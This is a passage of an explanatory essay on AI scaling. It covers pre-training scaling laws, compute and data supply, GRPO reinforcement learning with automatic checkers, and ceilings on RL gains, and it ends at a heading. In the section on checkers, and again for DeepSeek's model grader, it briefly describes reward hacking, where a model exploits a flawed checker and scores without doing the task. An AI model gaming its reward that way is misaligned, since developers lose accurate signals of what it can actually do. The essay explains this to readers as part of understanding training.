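| 100 | 1.886 | 0.069 | 1.8% |
| 1,000 | 1.863 | 0.046 | 1.2% |

Each tenfold increase in compute removes about a third of the remaining distance to the floor. The percentage cuts in the loss itself are much smaller than Kaplan's 11%, but the two formulas agree quite well for small models. For a model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens, near the top of Kaplan's range, the corrected formula gives a cut of 9.5% for ten times the compute. The percentage falls at larger scales because the floor makes up more and more of the remaining loss.

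The table doesn't establish that pre-training was nearly finished in 2022. It extrapolates far beyond the models used to fit the formula, and the standard error of the floor is 0.03, a fifth of Chinchilla's distance from it. Small reductions in loss can also matter a lot. Reducing it by 0.053 per token, as in the table's first step, makes a typical passage of 100 tokens nearly 200 times as probable. By this stage the model already predicts the easy tokens well, so the gains presumably come from tokens that require knowledge or reasoning. We can't use the formula to calculate how much useful ability these gains add.

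### Whether the law still holds

Published evidence gives no sign of a break in the scaling trend. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) reviews the literature and finds that nearly all studies still report a compute exponent of about 0.05 when they fit a formula with no floor on loss. It also cites OpenAI's accurate prediction of GPT-4's final loss on a body of the company's own code, which OpenAI made by fitting a curve with a floor to models that had used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute.

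However, the exponent depends on the formula. According to *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026), leaving out the floor can make an exponent look less than half its true size. A good fit also doesn't guarantee a good forecast. In *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026), Hoffmann's formula fit the original runs well, but its predictions for larger runs became less accurate as the gap in compute widened. For similar reasons, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats a scaling law as a local description of the data, not a theorem.

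*Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) tries to explain where the law comes from, using two measurable properties of a body of text. The first, γ, is how quickly uncertainty about the next token falls as a reader sees more of the preceding text, and the second, β (not the β in Hoffmann's formula), is how quickly the statistical link between two tokens fades with the distance between them. The paper predicts that when data is the bottleneck, the loss falls with an exponent of γ/(2β), and trained models matched this prediction without further adjustment. If that holds for frontier models too, slow returns to more text are a property of language, and there is no reason to expect a sudden bend in the curve. But outsiders can't check, because the leading companies don't routinely publish the losses of their newest models.

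### Whether developers kept raising compute

OpenAI used to increase training compute about a hundredfold from one numbered GPT model to the next, but it didn't do so for GPT-5. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), OpenAI probably used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, which had come out six months earlier.

Epoch's explanation is that OpenAI had found a cheaper way to get the same performance. Until about September 2024, most developers used 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. New reasoning techniques then let them cut pre-training compute roughly tenfold without losing performance. In Epoch's illustration, a developer who would have paid $200 million for pre-training and $2 million for post-training could now pay $20 million and $2 million. The saving is a rough estimate and varies from test to test. OpenAI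 could have applied the same techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have taken more experiments and time, and its rivals were catching up or already ahead in coding.

Other leading models besides GPT-5 were also modest in size. Epoch found that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, developers trained most of the best models with less than three times GPT-4's compute, even though the largest training runs were growing fivefold a year. Ord cites similar figures to support his claim that annual growth in frontier pre-training compute has fallen from more than tenfold to less than threefold.

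These figures cover only the final training run. OpenAI's total spending on compute for research rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* adds that most of the company's compute in 2024 went to experiments. So OpenAI could have afforded a larger training run for GPT-5 but chose to use its compute in other ways.

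Hardware also limited what OpenAI could do. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites Josh You, an analyst at Epoch, who estimates that a training run a hundred times larger than GPT-4's would have taken about 10^27 operations. OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025, and he thinks such a run would have tied up about half of them for three months, when the company also needed them for customers and experiments. He calls a hundredfold increase every two years unrealistic, because it would require ten times the capacity each year.

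Vladimir Nesov, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, made hardware the centre of his reply to the pessimists. The post he was answering, *How To Update if Pre-Training is Dead*, argued that anyone who had expected rapid progress because of scaling laws should now move a long way back. Nesov objected that the big increases in compute had barely begun. He estimated the speed of the largest training systems, past and planned:

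| Year | Chips | Operations per second | Relative to 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 24,000 A100 | 7 × 10^18 | 1 |
| 2024 | 100,000 H100 | 10^20 | 14 |
| 2026 | 400,000 GB200 or GB300 | 10^21 | 140 |
| 2028, perhaps later | – | 1.2 × 10^22 | 1,700 |

The step from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 covers only about a third of this path on a logarithmic scale. Nesov also thinks that GPT-4.5 arrived before the hardware that could run it economically. On the older servers, only models of about 1 to 3 trillion parameters were practical for long chains of reasoning. He estimates that GPT-4.5 has around 7 trillion parameters, and a model of that size would fit into a single rack of the newer machines.

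Ord says he disagrees with Nesov less than it may seem. He accepts the point about the cost of running large models, but sees it as one reason pre-training stalled, not as evidence that it didn't. Their accounts still lead to different forecasts. If the main cause was a shortage of hardware, pre-training should pick up again when the new data centres open, at least until the money runs short, which Nesov expects within a few years. If the returns from pre-training had fallen, developers would have less reason to use the new hardware for it.

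Events since then fit Nesov's account better. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it told reporters that it had built the model on its largest training run so far, with more than 100,000 GPUs in Texas (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). Epoch had predicted a year earlier that GPT-6 would probably take more compute than GPT-4.5. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* mentions plans to use 400,000 GPUs next.

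There appears to be no public estimate, in operations, of the training compute for Astra or any other closed frontier model of 2026. The closest is Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026), which states that training lasted 90 to 120 days and cost $500 million to $1 billion. Infobae gives no source for the duration, and the cost is the number of GPUs multiplied by the hours and an assumed hourly price. That duration and Nesov's figures for chip speed imply 0.8 to 1.0 × 10^27 operations, assuming the run used 40% of that speed.

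That would be 40 to 50 times the usual estimate for GPT-4, which is about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. The comparison with GPT-4.5 is much less certain. Epoch AI's *Models over 1e25 FLOP* gives a low-precision estimate of 6.4 × 10^25 for GPT-4.5, while Nesov calculates about 3 × 10^26, so Astra's run might be about 15 times as large by the first estimate or three times by the second. Since nobody outside OpenAI knows how much of the run was reinforcement learning, pre-training could account for most of the increase or little of it.

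Hardware for much larger training runs will soon exist. Jaeho Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculates that the largest data center could already repeat GPT-4's training more than 20 times a month. He expects a Microsoft site in Wisconsin to be capable of over 225 such runs a month by the end of 2027. A developer using that whole site for three months could train a model with nearly 700 times GPT-4's compute.

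### What a tenfold increase buys

The doubts about practical returns became public in November 2024, when the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, had improved on GPT-4 by much less than GPT-4 had on GPT-3, and wasn't reliably better at coding. OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025.

With GPT-4.5, OpenAI's engineers aimed for another tenfold jump in compute. Lockwood quotes OpenAI's Amin Tootoonchian in *GPT 4.5* as saying that the company had to train the model across several clusters because no single one was large enough. OpenAI charged 15 times as much for input text as it did with GPT-4o, and 10 times as much for output text. Many people found the result disappointing. You told Transformer he believes OpenAI considered the model worse at coding than a smaller one from Anthropic, and that this was "a big disaster" from the company's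 point of view.

GPT-4.5 disappointed people partly because, by early 2025, they were comparing it with models that had benefited from years of better methods and, in some cases, reasoning training. Nesov estimates that it had only about three times the compute of some of these models. He finds it very impressive compared with the original GPT-4 of March 2023. GPT-4.5 also had no reasoning training, so its release didn't show what RL could have achieved with a larger base model.

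tmychow, in *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, tried to measure the return directly. Meta released eight text-only Llama 3 models in 2024, from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, within eight months. Meta's methods can't have improved much in that time, so the differences between the models mostly reflect compute. tmychow fitted a trend to their test scores and used it to predict how much better than GPT-4 a model with ten times the compute should be. GPT-4.5 was on the trend or above it.

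This is good evidence against a collapse in returns but not against a decline. The calculation assumes that OpenAI's models improve with compute at the same rate as Meta's. It also assumes the tenfold increase in compute, but Epoch's low-precision estimate implies only about threefold. More importantly, nearly two years passed between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5, and better methods from those years should have lifted GPT-4.5 above a trend based on compute alone. If it only matched the trend, compute may have contributed less than the trend implies.

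xAI's Grok 4 is a second disappointing case. Transformer reports that xAI pre-trained it on more data than any earlier model, but that evaluators didn't find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology suggests that the company tried to "brute force" a result without the better algorithms its competitors had. Grok 4 therefore shows that compute can't make up for weaker methods, which is a different matter from whether more compute helps a developer with good ones.

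Ord thinks pre-training has contributed about half as much to progress since GPT-4 as it did before, and that the slump may be temporary or permanent. He suggests this may be because developers had already used all the books, so further scaling added only material such as Reddit comments. That would lower the value of compute without breaking the scaling law, which describes how well a model predicts text like its training data. A model can keep getting better at predicting forum comments without becoming much more useful.

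Developers have been more optimistic about their latest models. When Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, Oriol Vinyals of Google DeepMind, a co-author of the Chinchilla paper, credited improvements in both pre-training and post-training and said he saw no walls ahead. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement attributes the model to "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment". In the spring of 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told Big Technology (*OpenAI President Greg Brockman*) that the debate about how far text models can go was settled.

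In these statements, the companies don't specify how much of the improvement came from pre-training, and they are spending billions on the assumption that it works. The statements are still some evidence, because OpenAI was willing to shrink its training runs for GPT-5 when it had a better use for the compute. Astra's results on tests taken without written reasoning are more direct evidence that pre-training was still producing gains in 2026, though RL may have contributed to those results too.

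### How much text is left

At the NeurIPS conference in December 2024, Ilya Sutskever predicted that pre-training as we know it would end. He argued that compute keeps growing while data does not, since there is only one internet. In Hoffmann's formula, the B term shrinks only with more training text, so without more text even an infinitely large model's loss would stay above the floor.

In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022) estimated when developers might run out of text to train on, and they updated their figures in 2024. They began with Google's index of about 250 billion web pages. A page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token is about 4 bytes. Allowing for the uncertainty in each number, they estimated that the index holds 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% range from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. After removing duplicates, developers can use only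 10 to 40% of web text without making their models noticeably worse. But they can train on the same text several times, which Villalobos and colleagues count as multiplying it by 3 to 5. They put the effective supply at about 400 trillion tokens.

The largest datasets in 2024 had 10 to 15 trillion tokens and had been growing 2.4-fold a year. Accounting for limits on compute as well, the researchers expected a single training run to use the whole supply sometime between 2026 and 2032, most likely in 2028. At 20 tokens per parameter, such a run would take about 5 × 10^28 operations.

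Many developers use far more than 20 tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that this ratio gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget but doesn't account for the cost of running the model afterwards. A smaller model with extra training can be cheaper overall if many people use it. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that with five times as many tokens per parameter, the text would run out a year earlier, at about 6 × 10^27 operations. Nesov assumes a similar ratio, 120, for models that use only an eighth of their parameters on each token, a common design.

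On these figures, the forecast still looks reasonable in 2026. If Astra's run took around 10^27 operations, it used about a sixth of the lower limit, and a run of the same length on 400,000 similar GPUs would use two-thirds. The Wisconsin site could pass that limit in three months. But not every developer needs more text each year. Nesov puts the training data for two Chinese models of 2025, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2, at about 15 trillion tokens each, no more than Meta had used for Llama 3 a year before. These models show that a good model can be trained on that much text, but they are much smaller than the frontier models, which may need more.

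Repeating text helps only up to a point, and the estimate already includes it. Villalobos and colleagues rely on *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), whose experiments suggest that repeating text or adding computer code can make up for the loss of as much as 75% of the text. The model learns less from each further pass. The same experiments suggest that repetition could at most be equivalent to having between 3 and 15 times the original text, and reaching the upper end would take an inefficient number of passes. Developers typically make between one and four passes.

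Including private messages and closed social media could raise the raw total to about 3 quadrillion tokens of text, but datasets grow so fast that this would delay the shortage by only about a year and a half. Using this text would also violate the privacy of the people who wrote it, and no single company has access to all of it. The researchers think existing images and videos would not prevent a shortage either, though scientific and financial databases might add much more.

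The remaining option is synthetic text, which models write themselves. Models can produce plenty of it, since OpenAI's were reportedly generating 100 billion words a day by 2024, or about 36 trillion a year. But a model trained on another model's output can lose part of what was in the original human text. Suppose a fact appears in one sentence in a million, and a model reproduces it at exactly that rate. If the model writes a million sentences, there is a 37% chance that none of them contains the fact, in which case a successor trained only on those sentences can't learn it. When developers repeat this over several generations, rare material disappears and the text becomes more uniform and less realistic.

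The damage depends on how developers use the synthetic text. The studies that Villalobos and colleagues review found that mixing it with human text reduces the problem, because the human text keeps supplying the rare material. More varied synthetic text also helps. Training on synthetic text works best when a program can check the output and discard the errors, as in mathematics, programming and games. AlphaGeometry, a Google DeepMind system that solves geometry problems, learned entirely from synthetic examples. Ordinary prose can't be checked this way, and Villalobos and colleagues considered it unclear whether the success would carry over to it.

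More recent sources don't settle the question. In late 2025 Transformer still listed better synthetic data among the bottlenecks that companies were trying to remove, and Epoch AI said the supply of high-quality text might keep training compute from returning to its earlier growth. Villalobos and colleagues expect developers to get past the shortage with synthetic data, other kinds of data and more efficient learning, but they describe their case for the new data sources as mostly qualitative. If synthetic text turns out to be reliable only where programs can check it, it will add most to mathematics and code, where reinforcement learning has already had the most success.

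## Why does reinforcement learning work so well in mathematics and code?

Reinforcement learning needs a reliable way to score the model's attempts, but it doesn't depend on a growing supply of human text. In mathematics and code, a program can do the scoring, and the arithmetic of a single training step shows why this helps so much.

### One training step

Many developers use a method called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), or a variant of it. Suppose the task is a competition problem with a known answer. The model attempts it several times, and the attempts differ because the model picks each token partly at random. Researchers call each complete attempt a rollout. A checking program gives an attempt 1 point if its final answer matches the known one and 0 if it doesn't. The training program then calculates an "advantage" for each attempt:

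A = (r − m) / s

where r is the attempt's score, m is the mean score of the group, and s is the standard deviation, which measures how far the scores spread around the mean.

If 2 of 8 attempts are correct, m is 0.25 and s is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433. Each correct attempt gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters to make every token in the correct attempts a little more probable and every token in the wrong ones a little less probable, in proportion to the advantages. It also limits the size of each change. *DAPO* (2025) points out that with the usual limit of 20%, a token's probability can rise only from 1% to 1.2% in one update.

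| Correct attempts out of 8 | Standard deviation | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.500 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | – |

When all the attempts succeed or all fail, every score equals the mean, so the model learns nothing from the task. More generally, Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that the update from one task is the standard deviation of the scores multiplied by the difference between the average direction that makes the correct attempts more probable and the average direction that makes the wrong ones more probable. For a given difference, the update is therefore largest when half the attempts succeed.

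The training program can't identify which tokens made an attempt succeed, so a false step in a correct solution gets the same +1.73 as the step that solved the problem. Over many attempts, these errors in credit tend to cancel out, because useful steps appear more often in correct solutions than in wrong ones.

Unanimous groups, in which all attempts succeed or all fail, are common. If the model solves a task with probability p, a group of G attempts is unanimous with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. For a task that the model solves 5% of the time, a group of 8 attempts has a 66% chance of being unanimous. Bay and Yearick calculate from measured success rates on 215,608 mathematics problems that 44% of groups of 8 would produce no learning.

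*DAPO*, from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, discards groups of attempts that all succeed or all fail, and draws new tasks until the batch is full. This raised its model's score on the AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong school students, from 42% to 50%. With plain GRPO the model had reached 30%. *What Broke & Why* (2026) recommends the technique but notes that the discarded attempts still use compute. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) gives the expected number of attempts needed to see both a success and a failure as 1/(p(1 − p)) − 1, where p is the model's success rate on the task. That is 3 attempts at a success rate of 50%, about 10 at 10%, 100 at 1% and 1,000 at 0.1%. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) objects that discarding groups biases training towards tasks of medium difficulty, because the hardest tasks rarely produce a success within a fixed number of attempts.

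### What the method needs

Checking an answer has to be cheap and fast because training uses so many attempts. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, an experimental reasoning model, for 10,400 steps, with 32 questions per step and 16 attempts at each question, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). At one minute each, marking all 5.3 million attempts would take one person about 44 years of full-time work.

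The check also has to be accurate, although random mistakes do less harm than one might expect. Let p be the share of attempts that are correct, n the chance that the checker rejects a correct attempt, and f the chance that it accepts a wrong one. The average score is then

p(1 − n) + (1 − p)f = f + p(1 − n − f)

As long as n and f add to less than 1, the average score rises with p, so training still pushes the model towards correct answers. Random errors mainly make learning slower and noisier.

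This reasoning fails if the model can influence f. If one kind of wrong answer always passes, the model can get a perfect score by producing that kind every time. Raising the score this way, without doing the intended task, is called reward hacking. Hard tasks are the most exposed to it. If seven honest attempts fail and an eighth fools the checker, the eighth gets an advantage of +2.65, the highest possible in a group of eight. So a checker has to be hard to fool as well as right most of the time.

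Developers also need plenty of tasks, and must keep finding harder ones, because a model learns nothing from a task it solves on every attempt. In the *DAPO* experiments, the share of such tasks kept rising during training.

Finally, some attempts must already succeed, which pre-training makes possible. DeepSeek's researchers say their base model could produce plausible solutions for RL to select from because it had learned from a great deal of mathematics and code. The blog post *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* proposes that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to solve it, and predicts that AI will solve every task that is solvable and easy to verify. But the GRPO formula suggests that a model learns nothing from a task it never solves, however easy the answer is to check, so progress on such a task has to come from easier tasks or a better base model.

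### Answer keys, unit tests and proof checkers

Known answers meet these conditions well. Once someone has solved a problem, a program can check any number of attempts against the answer, using very little computation for each. Formulas are harder to compare because one quantity can take many forms, so *DAPO* used a language model to rewrite its questions to have whole-number answers. For example, a question with the answer (a + √b)/c became one with the answer a + b + c.

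However, an answer key can be used to check only the final answer, not the reasoning. DeepSeek's training set included 22,000 multiple-choice science questions, with four to eight options each. Eight blind guesses at a question with four options produce two correct answers on average, and the training program gives each correct guess the same +1.73 as an answer reached by sound reasoning. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because their correctness is hard to judge.

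For code, the checker runs the program on test inputs and compares the outputs with the correct ones. Incorrect programs can pass if the tests are weak. For example, if the task is to write a function that finds the largest number in a list, and every test list is in ascending order, a function that returns the last number will pass.

DeepSeek tried to avoid this. It collected 7,655 problems from two programming competition sites that don't publish their tests, and had an earlier model write programs to generate test inputs. It then removed any test that a correct human submission failed, and kept tests that exposed mistakes in incorrect submissions. The remaining tests catch mistakes that people have already made, but a model in training may make new ones that the tests miss.

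Formal proof checkers are the strictest of these tools. In a system such as Lean, the model writes its proof in a formal language, and the checker accepts it only if every step follows from the axioms and earlier results. It is very hard to get an invalid proof past the checker, but a mistake in translating the problem into the formal language can turn a deep conjecture into a trivial statement, and the checker would then accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem.

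### The first results: o1 and DeepSeek-R1

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) announced o1 in September. With one attempt per question, o1 solved 74% of the 2024 AIME, compared with 12% for GPT-4o, an earlier model without reasoning training. On Codeforces, a competitive programming site, o1 was rated 1,673, in the 89th percentile of human competitors, while GPT-4o was rated 808, in the 11th. OpenAI reported that o1's performance improved smoothly with more RL and with more time to reason, but published neither the training tasks nor the algorithm. People who compared an early version of o1 with GPT-4o strongly preferred o1's answers in mathematics, coding and data analysis, but not in some language tasks.

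A checker can also help after training. At the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a version of o1 with extra programming training generated many solutions to each problem and could submit 50 of them. OpenAI chose which to submit partly by running tests, and the model scored 213 points, compared with the 156 it would have scored by submitting at random.

DeepSeek published far more of its method in January 2025. It trained R1-Zero without the usual stage in which a model imitates worked solutions, and rewarded it for correct answers and for keeping its reasoning separate from the answer. During training, the model's AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, or 86.7% when the most common answer from 16 attempts was counted. Its answers also grew much longer and began to include checks and changes of approach that nobody had demonstrated to it. In the peer-reviewed version of the paper,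 *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) conclude that such gains mainly require hard questions, a reliable checker and enough compute, and do not need large-scale human annotation.

The AIME score jumped when DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length late in training, so part of the gain came from longer reasoning. The base model had also been trained on web pages containing answers written by OpenAI's models, and may have picked up some reasoning habits from them. Even so, the reinforcement learning took little compute for what it achieved. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, put it at 100,000 GPU-hours, or 3.75% of pre-training compute. They add that OpenAI used more than ten times as much RL compute for o3 as for o1.

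DeepSeek's experience with R1, the finished model, also shows that RL is harder to use when answers are slow or difficult to check. R1 reached the 96th percentile on Codeforces, where tests run quickly. On software engineering tasks, it was not much better than the model DeepSeek had started from. *DeepSeek-R1* attributes this to slow checks, which had kept the company from using RL on those tasks on a large scale. For general helpfulness, DeepSeek had to use another model as the grader. It did so only in the last 400 steps of training, because using the grader for longer led to reward hacking.

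### Mathematics and coding in late 2026

The AIME soon became too easy to tell the best models apart. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes a much harder test of the same name, with 50 research-level problems that can take experts weeks. A machine can still check the answers. The model submits a short Python function that returns its answer, often a whole number, and gets 1 point if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise.

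GPT-5 Pro solved 13% of the 48 problems that Epoch AI keeps private. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* then reported 31% for GPT-5.2 Pro, and its *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reported 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro. In September 2026, the Chinese technology site QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% and that Epoch AI considered the test saturated.

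Some of the last jump came from repairs to the test. In June 2026 Epoch released a new version after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, Epoch corrected 12 of the Tier 4 problems and removed 7. If no model could have scored on any of those 19 before, the highest possible score on the old version was about 62%, and GPT-5.4 Pro had already reached three-fifths of that. The improvement since then would still be large. Expert mathematicians had written and vetted these problems, so even carefully prepared answer keys can be wrong. The checking program can also be wrong. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that Epoch had to regrade one problem in January 2026 because of a mistake in its grader.

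The available results don't support the suspicion that OpenAI's models trained on FrontierMath problems. OpenAI paid for the benchmark and has access to 28 of the original 48 private problems, with solutions. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems OpenAI could see and 55% of those it couldn't, a difference Epoch AI does not consider significant.

Open problems are a harder test of the same skills. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reports that two users got GPT-5.4 Pro to solve a research problem that Epoch had rated "moderately interesting". Three other models could later solve it at least some of the time. For *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom chose 68 unsolved conjectures from the list of problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős and asked models to prove or disprove each one in Lean. GPT-6 Astra solved two of them (3%) with a budget of $300 per problem.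 Lean can check these proofs very reliably, so the difficulty is in finding them.

Coding shows a similar split. The best systems score near the maximum on a standard software engineering test, yet OpenAI's agents still fail most of the time at some of the company's own programming tasks. None of these scores isolates the effect of RL, since the newer models also had better pre-training and more inference compute. But the models improved fastest in the fields where RL has had the best checkers.

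### Building training environments

To train a model on longer tasks, developers build environments. Each contains a starting situation, actions the model can take, software that responds to those actions, and a check on the outcome. DeepSeek's simplest examples were 8,000 bug-fixing tasks taken from real reports on the code-sharing site GitHub. Each consisted of a description of the bug, the faulty code and tests that the code failed. An office task might start with a folder of invoices and an empty spreadsheet. The model would click and type, and a program would compare the finished cells with the correct totals. Every attempt needs a fresh copy of the environment, because an earlier attempt may have changed the files.

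The developers' own researchers built much of the training material for the published reasoning models, largely by adapting existing sources. The *DAPO* team collected 17,000 mathematics problems from the web and from competition sites, with some manual annotation. Models increasingly help with this work. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) review systems that construct working environments and suggest tasks by exploring live software in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*. They warn that generated tasks may be repetitive or impossible, and that an artificial environment may not behave like the real one.

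Building an environment takes skilled labour, and running it can take more computing time than checking a maths answer. If each of R1-Zero's 5.3 million attempts had needed ten minutes of testing, the tests would have taken nearly 900,000 machine-hours. Ordinary processors can run these tests more cheaply than GPUs, and many can run at once, but the model's next update may have to wait for the results. DeepSeek proposed running such tests in the background while training continues.

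The method has spread well beyond mathematics since then. R1 could not use a search engine or a calculator, but DeepSeek expected to fix this in its next version because environments for training tool use are not hard to build. By 2025 developers were also training models to use web browsers and spreadsheets, the practice that Dwarkesh Patel criticised. Yang and colleagues still describe reliable rewards as the main difficulty in such work. The model sees only part of the software's state at any time, and its early actions affect what it can do later. In plain GRPO, a run of a hundred clicks gets a single score, so every click receives the same advantage, even those that nearly made the run fail. A program can confirm that a spreadsheet's totals are right, but it usually can't judge the quality of a report based on them.

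## Does reinforcement learning reach a ceiling?

When developers train one model on one collection of problems, the gains from RL level off, and researchers can estimate the ceiling before the run ends. The most detailed evidence comes from Khatri and colleagues, who used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to study how RL results depend on compute. In most experiments, they trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with known answers.

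### The curve of a single training run

The researchers set aside 1,000 problems from a collection of about 53,000 and trained the model on the rest, going through them several times. After every 100 training steps, the model attempted each of the 1,000 problems 16 times. The pass rate is the share of those attempts that were correct. They then fitted an S-curve to the pass rates:

R = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (Cmid/C)^B)

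where R is the pass rate after C GPU-hours of RL, R0 is the pass rate at the start, and A is the ceiling. Cmid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises around that point.

For the team's standard setup, the best fit had a ceiling of 0.61 and an exponent B of 1.92. The table uses that ceiling and rounds the exponent to 2. The starting pass rate of 0.30 and the midpoint of 2,000 GPU-hours are illustrative assumptions.

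| RL compute | Pass rate | Gain since the row above | Distance to the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 GPU-hours | 0.455 | – | 0.155 |
| 4,000 GPU-hours | 0.548 | 0.093 | 0.062 |
| 8,000 GPU-hours | 0.592 | 0.044 | 0.018 |
| 16,000 GPU-hours | 0.605 | 0.013 | 0.005 |

At 4,000 hours, for example, Cmid/C is 0.5 and its square is 0.25, so the model has made 1/(1 + 0.25), or 80%, of its possible gain of 0.31. Well past the midpoint, each doubling of compute closes about three-quarters of the remaining gap to the ceiling. After 16,000 hours, unlimited further training would add only half a percentage point.

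The longest run used 100,000 GPU-hours. Khatri and colleagues fitted the S-curve to the first 50,000, leaving out the first 1,500 because early training is erratic, and estimated a ceiling of 0.645. The second half of the run closely followed this curve. They also tried a power law, the type of formula researchers use for pre-training. Fitted to the same data, it gave a ceiling of 1.0, meaning the model would eventually solve every problem on every attempt. When they left out the first 5,000 hours instead, the power law's ceiling fell to 0.74, while the S-curve's stayed at 0.645.

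This was a better test than most S-curve forecasts get, but also an easier one. The fitted midpoint for this run was about 10,900 GPU-hours. By 50,000 hours, the model had already made 93% of its total gain, so the researchers were predicting only the small gain that remained. Their success doesn't mean anyone could have found the ceiling from the first 5,000 hours, when the curve was still rising steeply.

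### What moves the ceiling

Some of the ceilings came from technical faults. Training systems use one program to generate attempts and another to update the model. The two round numbers differently, so they calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token, and the update depends on the ratio between those probabilities. When Khatri and colleagues made both programs use more precise numbers in the model's last layer, the ceiling rose from 0.52 to 0.61.

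The loss function, which turns the scores into adjustments to the model, also affected the ceiling. With *DAPO*'s version, the model stops learning from a token once the token's probability has changed by more than a set limit. Raising that limit raised the ceiling up to a point, but raising it further lowered the ceiling. A newer version, CISPO, limits the weight of such a token but still lets the model learn from it, and it reached a much higher ceiling.

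Other changes concern how much the developer invests in each step and in the model itself:

| Setup | Ceiling | Midpoint (GPU-hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard: 8 billion parameters, 768 attempts per step, up to 14,000 tokens per attempt | 0.610 | 2,542 |
| 512 attempts per step | 0.605 | 2,818 |
| 2,048 attempts per step | 0.645 | 10,909 |
| Up to 32,000 tokens per attempt | 0.645 | 11,272 |
| Larger model (Llama 4 Scout) | 0.710 | 4,242 |

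Three identical runs gave ceilings that varied by up to 0.015, so the researchers treat differences of less than 0.02 as noise. The first two rows are therefore equivalent, but the other increases are probably real. Llama 4 Scout, a Meta model that uses 17 billion parameters for each token, overtook the smaller model using a sixth of the smaller model's RL compute.

Larger batches and longer reasoning raise the ceiling but slow early progress. If both runs start at 0.30, the fitted curves predict that the standard run reaches 0.58 after 8,000 GPU-hours, while the run with 2,048 attempts per step reaches only 0.43. The second run overtakes the first just before 40,000 GPU-hours. A developer who chose between them after a short trial would pick the one with the lower ceiling.

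The effects of these choices aren't additive. Khatri and colleagues combined the best ones into a recipe called ScaleRL, then trained versions that each left one out, for 16,000 GPU-hours per version. All the versions had roughly the same ceiling and differed mainly in how fast they approached it. Even the numerical fix made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model once the other improvements were in place, though it still helped Llama 4 Scout.

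Training can also break down before it reaches any ceiling. As a model's answers grow longer, more of them hit the length limit unfinished. When this happened to 10 to 15% of answers, performance typically fell and did not recover without intervention. In the researchers' comparison, a recipe modelled on DeepSeek's became unstable after 6,000 GPU-hours. Someone who saw only the scores could mistake such a failure for the limit of RL.

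### One model and one set of problems

A pass rate cannot exceed 100%, so it must level off eventually. It is more informative that the curves flattened at 61 to 71%, when there was still plenty of room for improvement. But each ceiling is specific to the model, training method and set of problems.

One possible reason for the levelling off is that, as training continues, fewer problems produce the mix of successes and failures that this kind of RL learns from. ScaleRL permanently drops a problem once the model has solved it in at least 90% of attempts. New problems of the right difficulty might start the model improving again, but Khatri and colleagues reused the same set of problems, so their experiments don't test this.

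The researchers also trained one model on mathematics and code together. The curves for the two subjects had similar ceilings, 0.595 and 0.615, so the method isn't limited to mathematics. They leave longer tasks, where a model acts over many turns, to future work. They also warn that progress on held-out problems from the same collection may not carry over to other tests. In runs with small batches, scores on outside tests stopped rising while the pass rate on the held-out problems kept improving.

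Developers can also restart RL from a better model, which gives them a new curve with a different ceiling. Whether RL as a whole is reaching a plateau therefore depends partly on whether better starting models raise the ceiling.

### Better pre-training, higher ceilings

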